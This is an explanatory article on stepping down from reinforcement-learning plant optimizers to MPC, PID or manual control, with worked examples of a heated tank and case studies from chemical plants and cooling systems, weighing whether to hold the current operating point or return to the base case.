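# Stepping down from a learned plant optimizer to MPC, PID and manual control

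## The control layers of a plant and the operating point they hold

A large chemical plant runs under several layers of controllers. In the bottom layer, simple loops each move one valve to keep one measurement at its target. Slower programs above them choose the targets. Some plants now add a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually on a simulator. This learned optimizer picks targets or valve positions to cut cost or energy use or raise yield, and it may settle the plant at temperatures and flows that its engineers never used. When the optimizer fails or someone switches it off, control passes to the next simpler layer in a transfer called a step-down.

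A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling and condensing it. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on one column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. A learned controller now makes those adjustments, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the controller's vendor. Suppose that over some months the optimizer on a similar column has shifted the level, steam flow and waste-heat flow to values that nobody on shift has ever held, and an operator then switches it off. Can the older controls keep the column at those values, or must someone first move it back to conditions they were built for?

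### From the valve upward

The lowest layer is manual control, in which a person sets the valve position, at the pipe or from the control room, and no controller corrects it. The valve stays in that position until the person adjusts it again, so the layer's speed depends on how often the person attends to it, realistically every 15 minutes. The first large continuous plants ran this way around 1920, with one operator for each valve (Skogestad, 2023, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*).

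A PID loop (proportional, integral, derivative) replaces the hand with a formula. It subtracts a measurement $y$ from its target, the set-point $y_s$, to get the error $e = y_s - y$, and computes the valve position $u$:

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_c\,e(t) + \frac{K_c}{\tau_I}\int_{t_0}^{t} e\,dt' + K_c\,\tau_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term after the constant $u_0$ responds to the present error, the integral to the accumulated error, and the derivative to the error's rate of change. Engineers tune the loop by choosing $K_c$, $\tau_I$ and $\tau_D$. Process plants rarely use the derivative, so most of their loops are PI.

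The integral term matters most for a plant at an unfamiliar point. Once the error has settled at zero, the other two terms vanish, and the valve position equals $u_0$ plus the accumulated integral. Controllers of the 1920s had only the proportional term, so they settled away from the target and an operator had to correct $u_0$ by hand. Manufacturers then mechanised that correction as "automatic reset", which became the integral term. A modern loop can therefore find the valve position that a new operating point needs without anyone knowing it beforehand, as long as the loop stays stable there and the valve does not reach its limit.

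One control loop can also write the set-point of another. On a distillation column, a composition controller commonly writes the set-point of a temperature controller, which writes the set-point of a flow controller, which moves the valve. Skogestad calculates the response times when each loop is ten times slower than the one beneath it. If the flow loop responds in 10 seconds, the temperature loop takes 100 seconds and the composition loop about 17 minutes. A fourth loop, which sets the composition target to suit a unit downstream, takes nearly three hours.

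The gap in speed lets engineers tune each loop separately. If an outer loop with response time $\tau_1$ and an inner loop with response time $\tau_2$ both behave in the simplest way, their joint motion follows the roots of

$$\tau_1\tau_2 s^2 + \tau_1 s + 1 = 0$$

and these roots are real, which means that the pair does not oscillate, only if $\tau_1/\tau_2 \ge 4$. Skogestad's rule of thumb is a ratio of 4 at the least and preferably 10; at 3 or below the loops begin to disturb each other. The ratio is not a fixed property of the software. It depends on the process gain, which is how far a measurement finally moves for one unit of movement of an input. If the gain under the inner loop halves, that loop becomes about twice as slow, and a ratio of 5 drops to 2.5.

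Above the PID loops, some plants run linear model predictive control (MPC), which plans the moves of several inputs together, often once a minute or so. Its model describes deviations from a reference condition:

$$\delta x_{k+1} = A\,\delta x_k + B\,\delta u_k, \qquad \delta y_k = C\,\delta x_k$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant, $u$ the inputs, $y$ the measurements and $k$ the time step. Engineers usually fit the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ to tests in which they nudge the inputs of the running plant and record the response. The controller then looks for the inputs that make this cost smallest:

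$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} (y_k - y_{s,k})^{T} Q\,(y_k - y_{s,k}) + \Delta u_k^{T} R\,\Delta u_k$$

The weights $Q$ penalise distance from the set-points and the weights $R$ penalise large moves $\Delta u$. The search must also respect limits, such as a fully open valve or a maximum temperature. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle. The controller predicts from the state just measured, computes the best sequence of inputs over the next $N$ steps, applies only the first and discards the rest. At the next step it measures again and repeats the calculation. This corrects some of the model's errors because each prediction starts from a new measurement. Most industrial MPC sends set-points to PID loops instead of moving the valves directly.

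An optimizer may sit on top of the other control layers. The conventional version, real-time optimization, uses a steady-state model of the plant to minimise a cost, such as the price of feed and energy less the value of the product, and issues new set-points every few hours or days. Few plants have all the layers. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* describe real-time optimization as rare, MPC as mainly a tool of refineries and petrochemical plants, and manual control as still common. According to the vendor, Yokogawa (2023), PID and the more advanced conventional methods could not control the column at Yokkaichi, so the layer beneath the learned controller was an experienced operator.

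Most of this runs inside the distributed control system, or DCS, the network of computers through which operators control a plant. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a supervisory controller that sends set-points to local controllers around the site, which drive the valves and motors using their own sensor readings. So a plant that loses its optimizer normally still has its DCS.

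The safety instrumented system is separate from all these layers and has its own sensors, logic and valves. It forces the process into a safe state, often a shutdown, when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. NIST describes it as often independent of the ordinary controls, so that their failure does not disable it, though some newer designs exchange data with the DCS. It ends the run rather than taking over the work of a failed optimizer, and every step-down is meant to keep measurements from reaching its thresholds.

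### One heated tank

An operating point is the set of temperatures, pressures, flows and valve positions at which a plant runs steadily. A tank of water is enough to show why the whole set matters. The tank holds $V = 600$ litres, well stirred. Water enters at 20°C with flow $F$ and leaves at the same rate, and a heater supplies power $P$. With $c \approx 4.2$ kJ per litre and degree, and no heat lost through the walls, the temperature $T$ obeys

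$$cV\,\frac{dT}{dt} = cF\,(T_{in} - T) + P$$

At a flow of 1 litre per second, the tank needs 126 kW to stay at 50°C. One more kilowatt eventually warms it by $1/(cF) = 0.24$ degrees, which is the process gain. The tank completes 63% of this change after one time constant, $V/F = 10$ minutes, and 98% after four. If the thermometer sits at the end of an outlet pipe that holds 30 litres, its reading starts to change 30 seconds later, a delay called the dead time.

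Suppose that engineers built their models, tuned the heater's PI loop and wrote their procedures for these conditions. These conditions are then the base case, the plant's familiar operating point. An optimizer now halves the flow because the plant earns more that way. The thermometer still reads 50°C, so an operator who looks only at the temperature would see no difference. But the heater now needs only 63 kW, and the process gain has doubled to 0.48 degrees per kilowatt, the time constant to 20 minutes and the dead time to one minute.

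Simple controllers work well because most plants stay near one steady state, where a linear model is accurate enough. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) gives this as a main reason the chemical industry relies on PID, and adds that PID has trouble with strongly nonlinear processes that have no steady state in the desired range.

Engineers also tend to test their loops at the base case. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of fault recovery in a simulated chemical plant, reports a set-point change on each of eight PI loops, made from the nominal steady state and reversed two hours later. All eight settled without a serious alarm or a protective trip. This is good evidence about the loops at that steady state but little evidence about them elsewhere. The study also warns that the plant can cross a limit on the way to a set point that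 is within its permitted range.

### With every valve frozen

The most revealing question about an unfamiliar operating point is what the plant would do there if every valve and heater setting stayed fixed.

The plain tank has a stable operating point. If the incoming water turns 5 degrees colder while the heater stays at 63 kW, the tank cools by 5 degrees and settles there. The new temperature may be unwelcome, but it holds steady, and the tank warms up again when the incoming water does.

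The liquid level behaves differently if a pump draws water out at a fixed rate. If the inflow is 1 litre per second and exceeds the outflow by one percent, the tank gains 36 litres an hour, and nothing in the tank opposes the rise. With 180 litres of room left, it overflows after five hours. If the excess stops earlier, the level stays at the height it has reached. Engineers call this behaviour integrating, because the level adds up every past imbalance. Levels in distillation columns usually behave this way, which may be part of why the operators at Yokkaichi had to keep coming back to their valves.

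An open-loop unstable point is worse: a small deviation grows by itself. Let a heat-releasing reaction run in the tank, and let its heat output rise by $r$ kilowatts for each degree of warming. Leaving aside changes in concentration, a small temperature deviation $\delta T$ then follows

$$\frac{d\,\delta T}{dt} = \frac{r - cF}{cV}\,\delta T$$

Warming speeds up the reaction, which then releases more heat, while the flow of cold water carries heat away. The operating point is stable if the water removes more heat per degree of warming than the reaction adds. Suppose the reaction adds $r = 3$ kW per degree. At the base-case flow the water removes 4.2 kW per degree, so a deviation fades with a time constant of 35 minutes. The optimizer's point has the same temperature but half the flow, so the water removes only 2.1 kW per degree. That point is unstable, and a deviation doubles about every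 32 minutes.

A chart of the last week's temperatures may not show whether a tank is unstable, because both tanks look equally steady while the optimizer corrects the heater every minute. Skogestad stresses that only feedback can stabilise an unstable process, so an operator who freezes the valves to think removes what was holding the tank at its operating point. A person can supply the feedback by watching and adjusting if the deviation takes half an hour to double, but nobody can do so for long if it doubles in ten seconds.

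### How a learned controller comes about

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment, which for a plant is normally a simulator during training. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, set out the standard form. At each step $t$ the agent receives the state $s_t$, such as the current levels and temperatures, and outputs an action $a_t$, such as a valve position. The simulator computes the next state and a reward $R$, a number that engineers have defined to be high when, say, steam use is low and the level is near its target. Training searches for the policy $\pi$, a rule from states to actions, with the largest expected total reward

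$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is typically a neural network. The agent tries many variations of its actions, and the training algorithm shifts the network's weights toward those that led to more reward. The finished network turns measurements into actions directly, without the search that MPC repeats at every step.

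As a further condition, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) requires the state to stay within the plant's limits with at least a chosen probability. This condition applies while the policy is running. Unless engineers add a term for it, the formula does not reward staying near the base case or where a PI loop could take over. A well-trained policy can therefore leave the plant in a state that the older layers cannot manage, and training would not have flagged this as a fault. Bloor and colleagues also point out that standard reinforcement learning methods do not by themselves guarantee stability, which control engineers ordinarily expect.

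When a learned optimizer is switched off, the control that remains depends on what its outputs were connected to. Some learned optimizers write set-points for lower loops. Bloor and colleagues cite their own design, in which a learned agent sets the schedule and an MPC layer below carries it out within the limits. When such an agent stops, the loops beneath it are already running and can keep working toward the last set-points they received. Other learned controllers, including the one at Yokkaichi, move the valves themselves. When one of these stops, the valves stay where they are until a person moves them or an idle PID loop starts up.

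It helps to check separately whether a layer taking over can hold the plant at its current operating point, handle the switch, and return the plant to the base case, because it may be able to do one but not another. At half flow and without the reaction, the tank is stable, and a sound PI loop could hold it at 50°C for months. But if that loop starts with the base-case heater power still stored in its integral, the heater jumps from 63 to 126 kW at the moment of transfer, enough to warm the tank by 30 degrees if nothing corrected it. Engineers prevent such jumps with bumpless transfer. The loop also cannot return the tank to the base case, because it adjusts only the heater and the tank left the base case through a change in flow. With the reaction running, an operator who sets the heater and leaves it there cannot hold the tank at half flow. The same operator could still return it to the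 base case by raising the flow and adjusting the heater together before the deviation has had time to double.

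## What learned controllers in working plants fall back on

The fullest public record of a learned controller moving valves in a chemical plant is from the column at Yokkaichi, though nearly all of it comes from the vendor, Yokogawa. The controller uses FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it set two valves on the column, which purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Yokogawa (2022) called this 35-day run a world first. The plant then belonged to JSR, whose elastomers business became ENEOS Materials that April.

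### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The companies gave the controller more authority in steps. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, trained the controller on it and compared its behaviour with past operating records. Operators then typed the controller's proposed valve positions into the DCS by hand, according to Yokogawa's undated customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*. The engineers let the controller write the positions directly only after that. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold.

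When Yokogawa asked the plant's staff whether they had worried about AI running the plant, they answered that "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". For these two valves, that meant manual control, because they had no automatic control other than the AI. In the same interview, the staff recalled how often operators had to step in by hand when something disturbed the column.

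Chai (2026), a Yokogawa manager, explains in the slides *From Automation to Autonomy* that a PID loop controlled the column's liquid level while operators set the two waste-heat valves, A and B. Failed attempts to automate the column included MPC and rule-based automation. The "normal DCS operation" in the remark therefore probably means that the level loop and the interlocks keep working while an operator enters positions for A and B on a DCS screen. The plant has no MPC to step down to for these valves.

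The steam figures give a rough idea of how far the column has moved from its manual operating point. Yokogawa reports that the column uses 40% less steam than under manual control, because the controller uses more waste heat and steam only makes up the shortfall. Suppose, for illustration, that waste heat and steam each used to supply 100 units of heat and that the column still needs 200. With 40% less steam, it takes 140 units from waste heat and 60 from steam. If the waste-heat supply then drops by 10%, steam must rise by 14 units, rather than the 10 needed before. An operator who takes over at this point would have to make a larger correction for the same upstream disturbance, but the steam valve would also have more room to open.

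Nobody has published a trial in which staff switched the learned controller off at an operating point that manual control had never used and timed how long the level stayed in range. Yokogawa lists planned responses to an AI malfunction among the safety measures of the 2022 test but does not describe them. Operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, but the public accounts do not record whether anyone did or how the level then behaved. The plant's staff use a model that keeps the level within a range of 5% either side of its target, which they hope to narrow to about 2%.

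The staff also said they would go back to the current version of the AI model if the new version they were preparing failed. This protects the plant against a bad update, but not against a failure of the computer that runs both versions or false readings from a sensor that both need.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing in which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa reported no problems in that time and said the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the customer story, however, a new, more stable version started up in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, they conflict. By July 2026, Chai counted three years of full operation. Such a long run is good evidence that the learned controller is reliable,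 but it also means there were few chances to see the manual layer take over.

Yokogawa has since announced, in the Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), that the new version of its CENTUM control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, the learned controller in that version runs as a block inside the field control station, the computer that also executes the PID loops, and operators watch it as they would a PID loop. This account needs confirmation. If it is right, a broken connection to an outside computer would no longer stop the controller, but a fault in the station could stop both the AI and the loops beneath it.

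### Fadhili and Kawasaki

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several FKDPP agents work together on the acid gas removal unit, where an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas and steam then drives them out so the solution can be reused. According to Yokogawa (2025), engineers trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and integrated them with the plant's existing CENTUM VP system. The safety and interlock functions beneath the agents stayed fully intact, according to *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live.

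In October 2025, Yokogawa reported initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Engineer Live repeats the figures without an independent check.

Neither account gives a rule for switching the agents off or identifies the controls that would replace them. The drop in manual interventions suggests that operators used to correct some form of automatic control, which could have been PID loops alone or PID loops under an MPC. The difference matters because the agents save money by circulating less amine, which leaves the unit less spare capacity when the incoming gas turns more acidic. While the agents are running, they can raise the circulation. If they stop and leave a low flow set-point behind, a flow loop will hold that flow until some other controller or a person detects the change and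 raises the set-point.

Published detail is just as limited for the ENEOS refinery at Kawasaki, where the oil company and the Tokyo AI firm Preferred Networks have automated two units. Their system has run a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). A crude oil distillation unit followed in January 2024. The system there monitors 24 key variables and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). ENEOS describes both systems as in regular operation on its web page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

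A step-down would be difficult on the crude unit because its AI system also works through changes of crude oil, when the feed is shifting and there is no steady operating point to hold. If the system stopped halfway through a change, operators or another controller would have to take over 13 valves in motion. The 2024 announcement compares the AI only with manual operation and does not describe a fallback. MPC is most common in refineries and petrochemical plants, so Kawasaki may well have an MPC controller in reserve, but the companies have not said so.

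### Google's data centres

Operators of cooling systems have published much more about switching off learned controllers. Google began in 2016 with a system that recommended changes for data centre staff to make themselves. The staff found this too laborious, and by 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use for many combinations of actions, and sent the best permitted combination to the site. The local control system checked that combination against its own limits before carrying it out.

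*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety mechanisms, four of which deal with leaving AI control. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically fails over to a "neutral state". The transfer is smooth to prevent sudden changes, ordinary on-site rules serve as a backup, and a human can override the AI at any time. Two other mechanisms screen the AI's actions beforehand. The program discards low-confidence actions, and both the cloud and the site check the rest against safety limits. Google also monitored the plant continuously for broken limits and kept the cloud and the site in constant communication.

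Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state, but the phrase suggests fixed, familiar settings rather than the last ones the AI set. If so, Google decided in advance to return the plant to the fixed settings instead of using the on-site rules to hold it where the AI had left it.

Google also deliberately limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have, accepting smaller savings to keep the plant closer to conditions that the on-site rules can handle. Even so, the AI surprised experienced staff, for instance by producing colder water than normal in winter to save energy. Google reported average energy savings of around 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier, based on energy use per unit of cooling compared with historical performance before the AI. It published no results from an actual failover. It planned to widen the operating range as the technology matured, which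 would also have left the plant further from the conditions the rules can handle if a failover occurred.

### Two buildings and a daily handover

DeepMind and Google later adapted the method to commercial buildings together with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. Both sites have a chiller plant, in which refrigeration machines cool water for the buildings and towers release the heat outdoors. Hand-written rules, called the sequence of operations, normally determine which machines run and which set-points the local control loops use.

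The learned controller, BCOOLER, took over those decisions. At one site it had 12 outputs, including the water temperature of each of three chillers, the flow of cooling water to the towers and the number of pumps in use. The local control loops beneath it stayed in service. The team had no simulator accurate enough for training, so BCOOLER learned from the plant's records and retrained every day on new data.

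Every five minutes BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of set-points and machines. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination $a$ and the extreme value that each of 24 limited measurements will reach over the next 15 minutes. For a measurement $c$ with upper limit $u$, a combination stays in the running only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their spread, and the team set $\alpha$ to 1. The more the networks' predictions differ, the further from the limit the average has to be. Most of the time BCOOLER then picks the combination with the best predicted energy use, again with a penalty for spread. In 5% of cases it tries a promising but less certain one to learn more. The test looks 15 minutes ahead and covers only the plant's limits. BCOOLER does not check whether the rule sequence could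 handle the state an action leads to.

BCOOLER had the most explicit switch-off rules of any of these cases. The rule sequence was in charge by default, and the AI could act only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rule sequence automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it found no permitted action because of a software fault or conflicting limits. The team and Trane could also disable it by hand if its recommendations made them uneasy. Someone at Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

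These rules came into use during the tests. Luo and colleagues report that the limits sometimes contradicted each other and left no action to choose, and that they traced bad sensor data after the building system had "kicked out" the AI. They do not say how often these events happened or what temperatures followed.

The planned handovers were far more frequent. To compare the two controllers in similar weather, the team alternated them daily for three months at each site. That makes roughly 45 transfers from the AI to the rules per building if no days were lost, though one test paused for part of August 2021. No other case has nearly as many step-downs. But the team excluded the two hours after each handover from its analysis, so that the effects of one controller would not be counted towards the other. The published results therefore leave out the period when problems with a step-down would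 most likely appear.

The remaining hours still provide indirect evidence. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other, while both controllers stayed within the limits at similar rates. If the rule sequence had regularly failed to recover the plant from the AI's operating point, the failures would probably have affected those rates.

The rules were not required to hold the AI's operating point, however. They used their own set-points, so every handover to them started moving the plant back towards its old conditions. The AI and the rules differed most when the plant had spare capacity. BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather at low load and the least on hot days at high load, when the machines ran close to their maximum and there were few choices left. The AI and the rules would therefore have been closest when the plant had the least room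 for a mistake, which makes these buildings a comparatively easy test of handover.

In the tests, chillers had to wait two hours between switching on and off, which could make a handover harder. If this limit also applies to the rule sequence, the rules may have to work for up to two hours with more or fewer chillers than they would have chosen. Luo and colleagues found that choosing how many chillers to run was hard to learn because the choice has long-lasting effects, and they used hand-written rules for it even inside BCOOLER.

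A learned set-point can also include a correction for a faulty sensor that the fallback controller lacks. The thermometer in one chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C). BCOOLER learned to give the chiller a set-point of 47°F, which delivered 45°F in the pipe. If a simple rule took over and set the chiller to 45°F, the water in the pipe would fall to 43°F, which wastes energy but stays within the limit. If the chiller's thermometer had read 2°F too low instead, the same rule would have delivered water at 47°F and broken the limit.

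### Advice that operators carry out

Evonik Oxeno, a German producer of chemicals with four carbon atoms, took a more cautious approach. In November 2026 it announced that it was using AI-based models in live operation at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. The models combine process physics with machine learning, draw on more than a million precalculated simulations and recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review each recommendation before adjusting the plant, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing's description of the company's published method.

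Average daily steam use on a column that separates 1-butene fell by 6% after operators received a dashboard based on the model in late 2024. The company's own researchers compared steam use before and after, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the drop.

If these models fail, no controller has to take over, because the loops keep working towards set-points that a person entered. Months of good advice could still move a column to an operating point that nobody tuned its loops for, but the operators would know how it got there because they made every change themselves. Evonik Oxeno is now developing automatic transfer of the models' results to its control systems. Google moved from advice to direct control between 2016 and 2018, and if Evonik Oxeno does the same, it too would need a rule for switching the models off.

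### How many of the layers exist

The table sets out which layers the companies and researchers have described.

| Site | What the AI sets | MPC beneath it | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Two valve positions | Tried without success | An operator, beside a PID level loop |
| Fadhili gas unit | Not specified | Not published | Unspecified controls in the existing DCS |
| Kawasaki crude unit | 13 valves | Not published | Not published |
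| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | None described | A neutral state; on-site rules |
| Two Trane sites | Set-points and running machines | None described | Rule sequence above local loops |
| Evonik Oxeno | Nothing; it advises | Not published | The operator is already in charge |

None of these sites is confirmed to have the full sequence of optimizer, MPC, PID and manual control. Fadhili and Kawasaki might have an unreported one, since press releases tend to describe the new controller and leave out the old ones. The two valves at Yokkaichi have no MPC layer, and the cooling systems use hand-written rules in place of MPC.

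This pattern is likely to continue because of how companies choose sites for learned controllers. Chai lists three kinds of process as ideal candidates for FKDPP: those that advanced control cannot fully handle, those run only by hand, and those whose set-points operators must change often. A vendor that follows this list will often install learned controllers where the middle layers are weak or absent. An operator who switches off such a controller goes straight to manual control, or to PID loops whose set-points someone has to keep adjusting.

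Chai reports that one global mining company has 3,000 basic controllers across more than 30 sites, but only 100 advanced controllers (a group that includes MPC) and 10 real-time optimizers. Even if each optimizer served a different site, about two thirds of the sites would have none. The company also reported a shortage of experienced control engineers and losses from poorly performing controllers.

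An installed fallback layer may also be off when the plant needs it. Yokogawa notes that at many plants, experienced operators have to suspend PID and advanced control and set outputs themselves when, for example, rain suddenly cools the equipment. If a learned controller fails in the same rainstorm, the automatic layers beneath it may also be unable to cope, leaving the plant in manual control within minutes.

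## Holding the plant where it is, or returning it to the base case first

When a learned optimizer stops, what happens next often depends on a setting an engineer chose long before. Suppliers support both holding the plant where it is and returning it to the base case, and they leave the choice to the customer. Honeywell's *UDC 3300 Process Controller Product Manual* (2000) says that a PID controller that loses its link to the computer above it can be set to keep its mode and output, go to automatic control at the last set-point, or go to manual with a preset failsafe output. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* describes a similar choice for a loop whose output fails, which can use either the last output or a preset one.

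Holding an output freezes the valve in position whatever the plant does, while holding an operating point leaves a control loop moving the valve to keep the measurement at its last set-point. A column in the trade magazine Control describes a plant whose main controller failed. The output cards held their last values, as configured, and the fuel valves of a fired heater stayed open far enough to overheat the furnace before anyone could act. The better argument for holding the plant where it is therefore assumes that a feedback controller is still working.

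### The case for holding

Feedback can correct an error without knowing its cause. An article by the International Society of Automation, or ISA, calls it the only mechanism that responds satisfactorily to changes nobody measures, such as rainfall or a fouled heat exchanger. Feedback also tolerates a poor model. Suppose a controller measures an error $e_k$, works out the full correction from an assumed process gain $G_m$, applies a fraction $\lambda$ of it and waits for the plant to settle. If the true gain is $G$, the next error is

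$$e_{k+1} = \left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{G}{G_m}\right)e_k$$

The error shrinks as long as $\lambda G/G_m$ lies between 0 and 2. The heated tank described earlier has a gain of 0.24 degrees per kilowatt at the base case and 0.48 at half flow, so at half flow a base-case model underestimates the gain by half. If the controller applies full corrections there, the error changes sign each time and never shrinks. Half corrections remove the error in one step, so a controller that makes smaller corrections can hold the plant at a point its model describes badly.

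Moving the plant is also a disturbance. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, cites estimates that safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation, and that half of those in refining occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. These figures are old (the first rests on data from 1992), and moving a running plant between two operating points is milder than a cold start. But the board blames non-routine procedures and unexpected situations, and a crew that had never practised returning to the base case would face both. Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024) also describes transitions between operating states as often the most hazardous periods in a chemical facility.

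Returning to the base case is riskier if something is broken, because the return may depend on the valve or sensor that caused the trouble. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety leaflet *Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024) calls upsets "the time to slow down and think" and warns against simply repeating whatever fixed the last one. Going back to the base case out of habit could be that kind of mistake.

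Ed Marszal, a safety consultant quoted in the Control column, would go further and "set all controllers to hold the last valid output value", even after the furnace accident. He wants to disturb the plant only when there is a real demand on the safety system. The columnist roughly estimates that a plant that trips at every controller failure trips needlessly two times out of three, because a process with frozen outputs may stay put, drift away from its trip limit or drift towards it, and only the last is dangerous. That holds only if the three outcomes are equally likely, which is doubtful for a plant that an optimizer has pushed close to a limit. Marszal also compares holding with an immediate shutdown, whereas a slow, supervised return to the base case would avoid many of the problems he has in mind.

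Sometimes the plant can no longer run at the base case. Suppose the tank's heater can supply at most 150 kW and the incoming water has cooled from 20°C to 10°C since the summer. At the base-case flow, the tank now needs 168 kW to stay at 50°C, so with the heater at its maximum it would settle at about 46°C. At the optimizer's point, which is half that flow, the tank needs only 84 kW and can still supply water at the right temperature.

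For a plant with customers, meeting the product specification matters more than running at a familiar operating point. *Safe-Parking of Networked Process Systems with Recycle Streams* examines faults in a process with two reactors and a separator. After a fault in the first reactor, a well-chosen temporary operating point for that reactor kept the downstream unit at its normal conditions and left the product unchanged. After a fault in the second reactor, no such point existed and the whole plant had to move. An unfamiliar operating point can therefore keep the product within specification, depending on which equipment has failed.

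### The case for returning

The older controllers may be much less capable away from the conditions they were built for. In *Switching off*, the control consultant Boder explains that a model can fit the plant when engineers identify it, but later fit too poorly to satisfy operators because the unit is running at a different feed rate. A predictive controller can also work well most of the time but badly when the plant enters a strongly nonlinear region. Boder is describing ordinary MPC, without a learned optimizer to take the plant further from its usual range.

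If a gain changes sign, making smaller corrections no longer helps. Buenemann's post for the vendor Imubit, *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC*, gives the example of a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. One of its gains changes sign as the unit moves from under-cracking to over-cracking. In the formula above, $G/G_m$ becomes negative, and every correction makes the error larger, however small $\lambda$ is. A linear controller that takes over after the sign change would push the plant the wrong way.

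An alarm set five degrees above the base-case temperature sounds constantly if the optimizer runs the plant six degrees hotter than the base case, and sounds late if the optimizer runs it ten degrees cooler. Valve positions in written procedures may also be wrong for the new flow.

The crew has little time to act because optimizers make money by running close to limits. In Hebert's *Under the Hood with MPC* (2012), systems integrator Richard McCormick says that MPC removes the "safety cushion" that otherwise keeps a process away from its constraints. In Chemical Processing's *How To Manage Upsets and Achieve a Stable Condition*, human factors engineer Dave Strobhar describes a similar effect from automatic trips. A unit that ran at 490 degrees with a shutdown at 500 tends to run at 499 once an automatic trip is in place. If the temperature starts to climb by half a degree a minute when the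 optimizer stops, the crew has two minutes before the shutdown instead of 20.

The crew may also be out of practice at manual control, but at the base case an operator at least knows roughly where each valve should be. McCormick told Hebert that operators "easily and quickly" lose their feel for how far to move the inputs when MPC is out of service, and that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with US and foreign partners, lists the loss of manual operating skills among the risks of AI.

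According to Strobhar, companies used to reward operators for keeping a unit running through an upset "by our fingertips". Many large companies now prefer to shut the unit down, stabilise it and make decisions once things are calmer. This supports the demand for a quiet, known state. However, that state is a shutdown rather than the base case, and every shutdown leads to a startup, which the CSB warns about.

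Official guidance does not settle whether to hold the plant where it is or return it to the base case first. CISA tells plant owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems and to maintain "a known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour, which seems to support returning. It also wants AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations, which seems to support holding. AIChE's *Abnormal Situation Management* recommends returning the process to normal when people notice something abnormal and have no time to analyse it, while AIChE's leaflet on upsets advises people to slow down and think. These are compatible if the choice depends on how much time there is, which depends largely on why the optimizer is off.

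### Five reasons for switching off

The table gives a starting judgement for each reason. These judgements can change at a particular plant, especially if the operating point is unstable.

| Reason | Is the point still acceptable? | Is the controller below fit for it? | How much time? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost network link | Usually | Often, if it has valid set-points | Hours at a stable point | Hold, then review |
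| Broken sensor | Unclear until someone checks another instrument | Not if it needs the same sensor | Minutes | Hold briefly and check |
| Bad decisions by the optimizer | Doubtful | Better nearer the base case | Minutes to an hour | Return |
| Operator's unease | Usually | Often | Hours | Hold, then plan a return |
| Equipment failure | Often impossible to keep | Only with enough working valves | Seconds to hours | A temporary point or shutdown |

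Losing the link to the optimizer is not evidence that the operating point is bad. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes a PID loop that waits a set time for a new set-point from the computer, then changes mode according to its settings. The last set-point was right when it arrived, but it goes out of date. Imubit's *AI Process Optimization* gives a typical interval of 2 to 10 minutes between the set-points its learned controller writes, so after an hour without a link the plant has missed 6 to 30 updates. That may not matter when the plant is steady, but it could during a change of feed.

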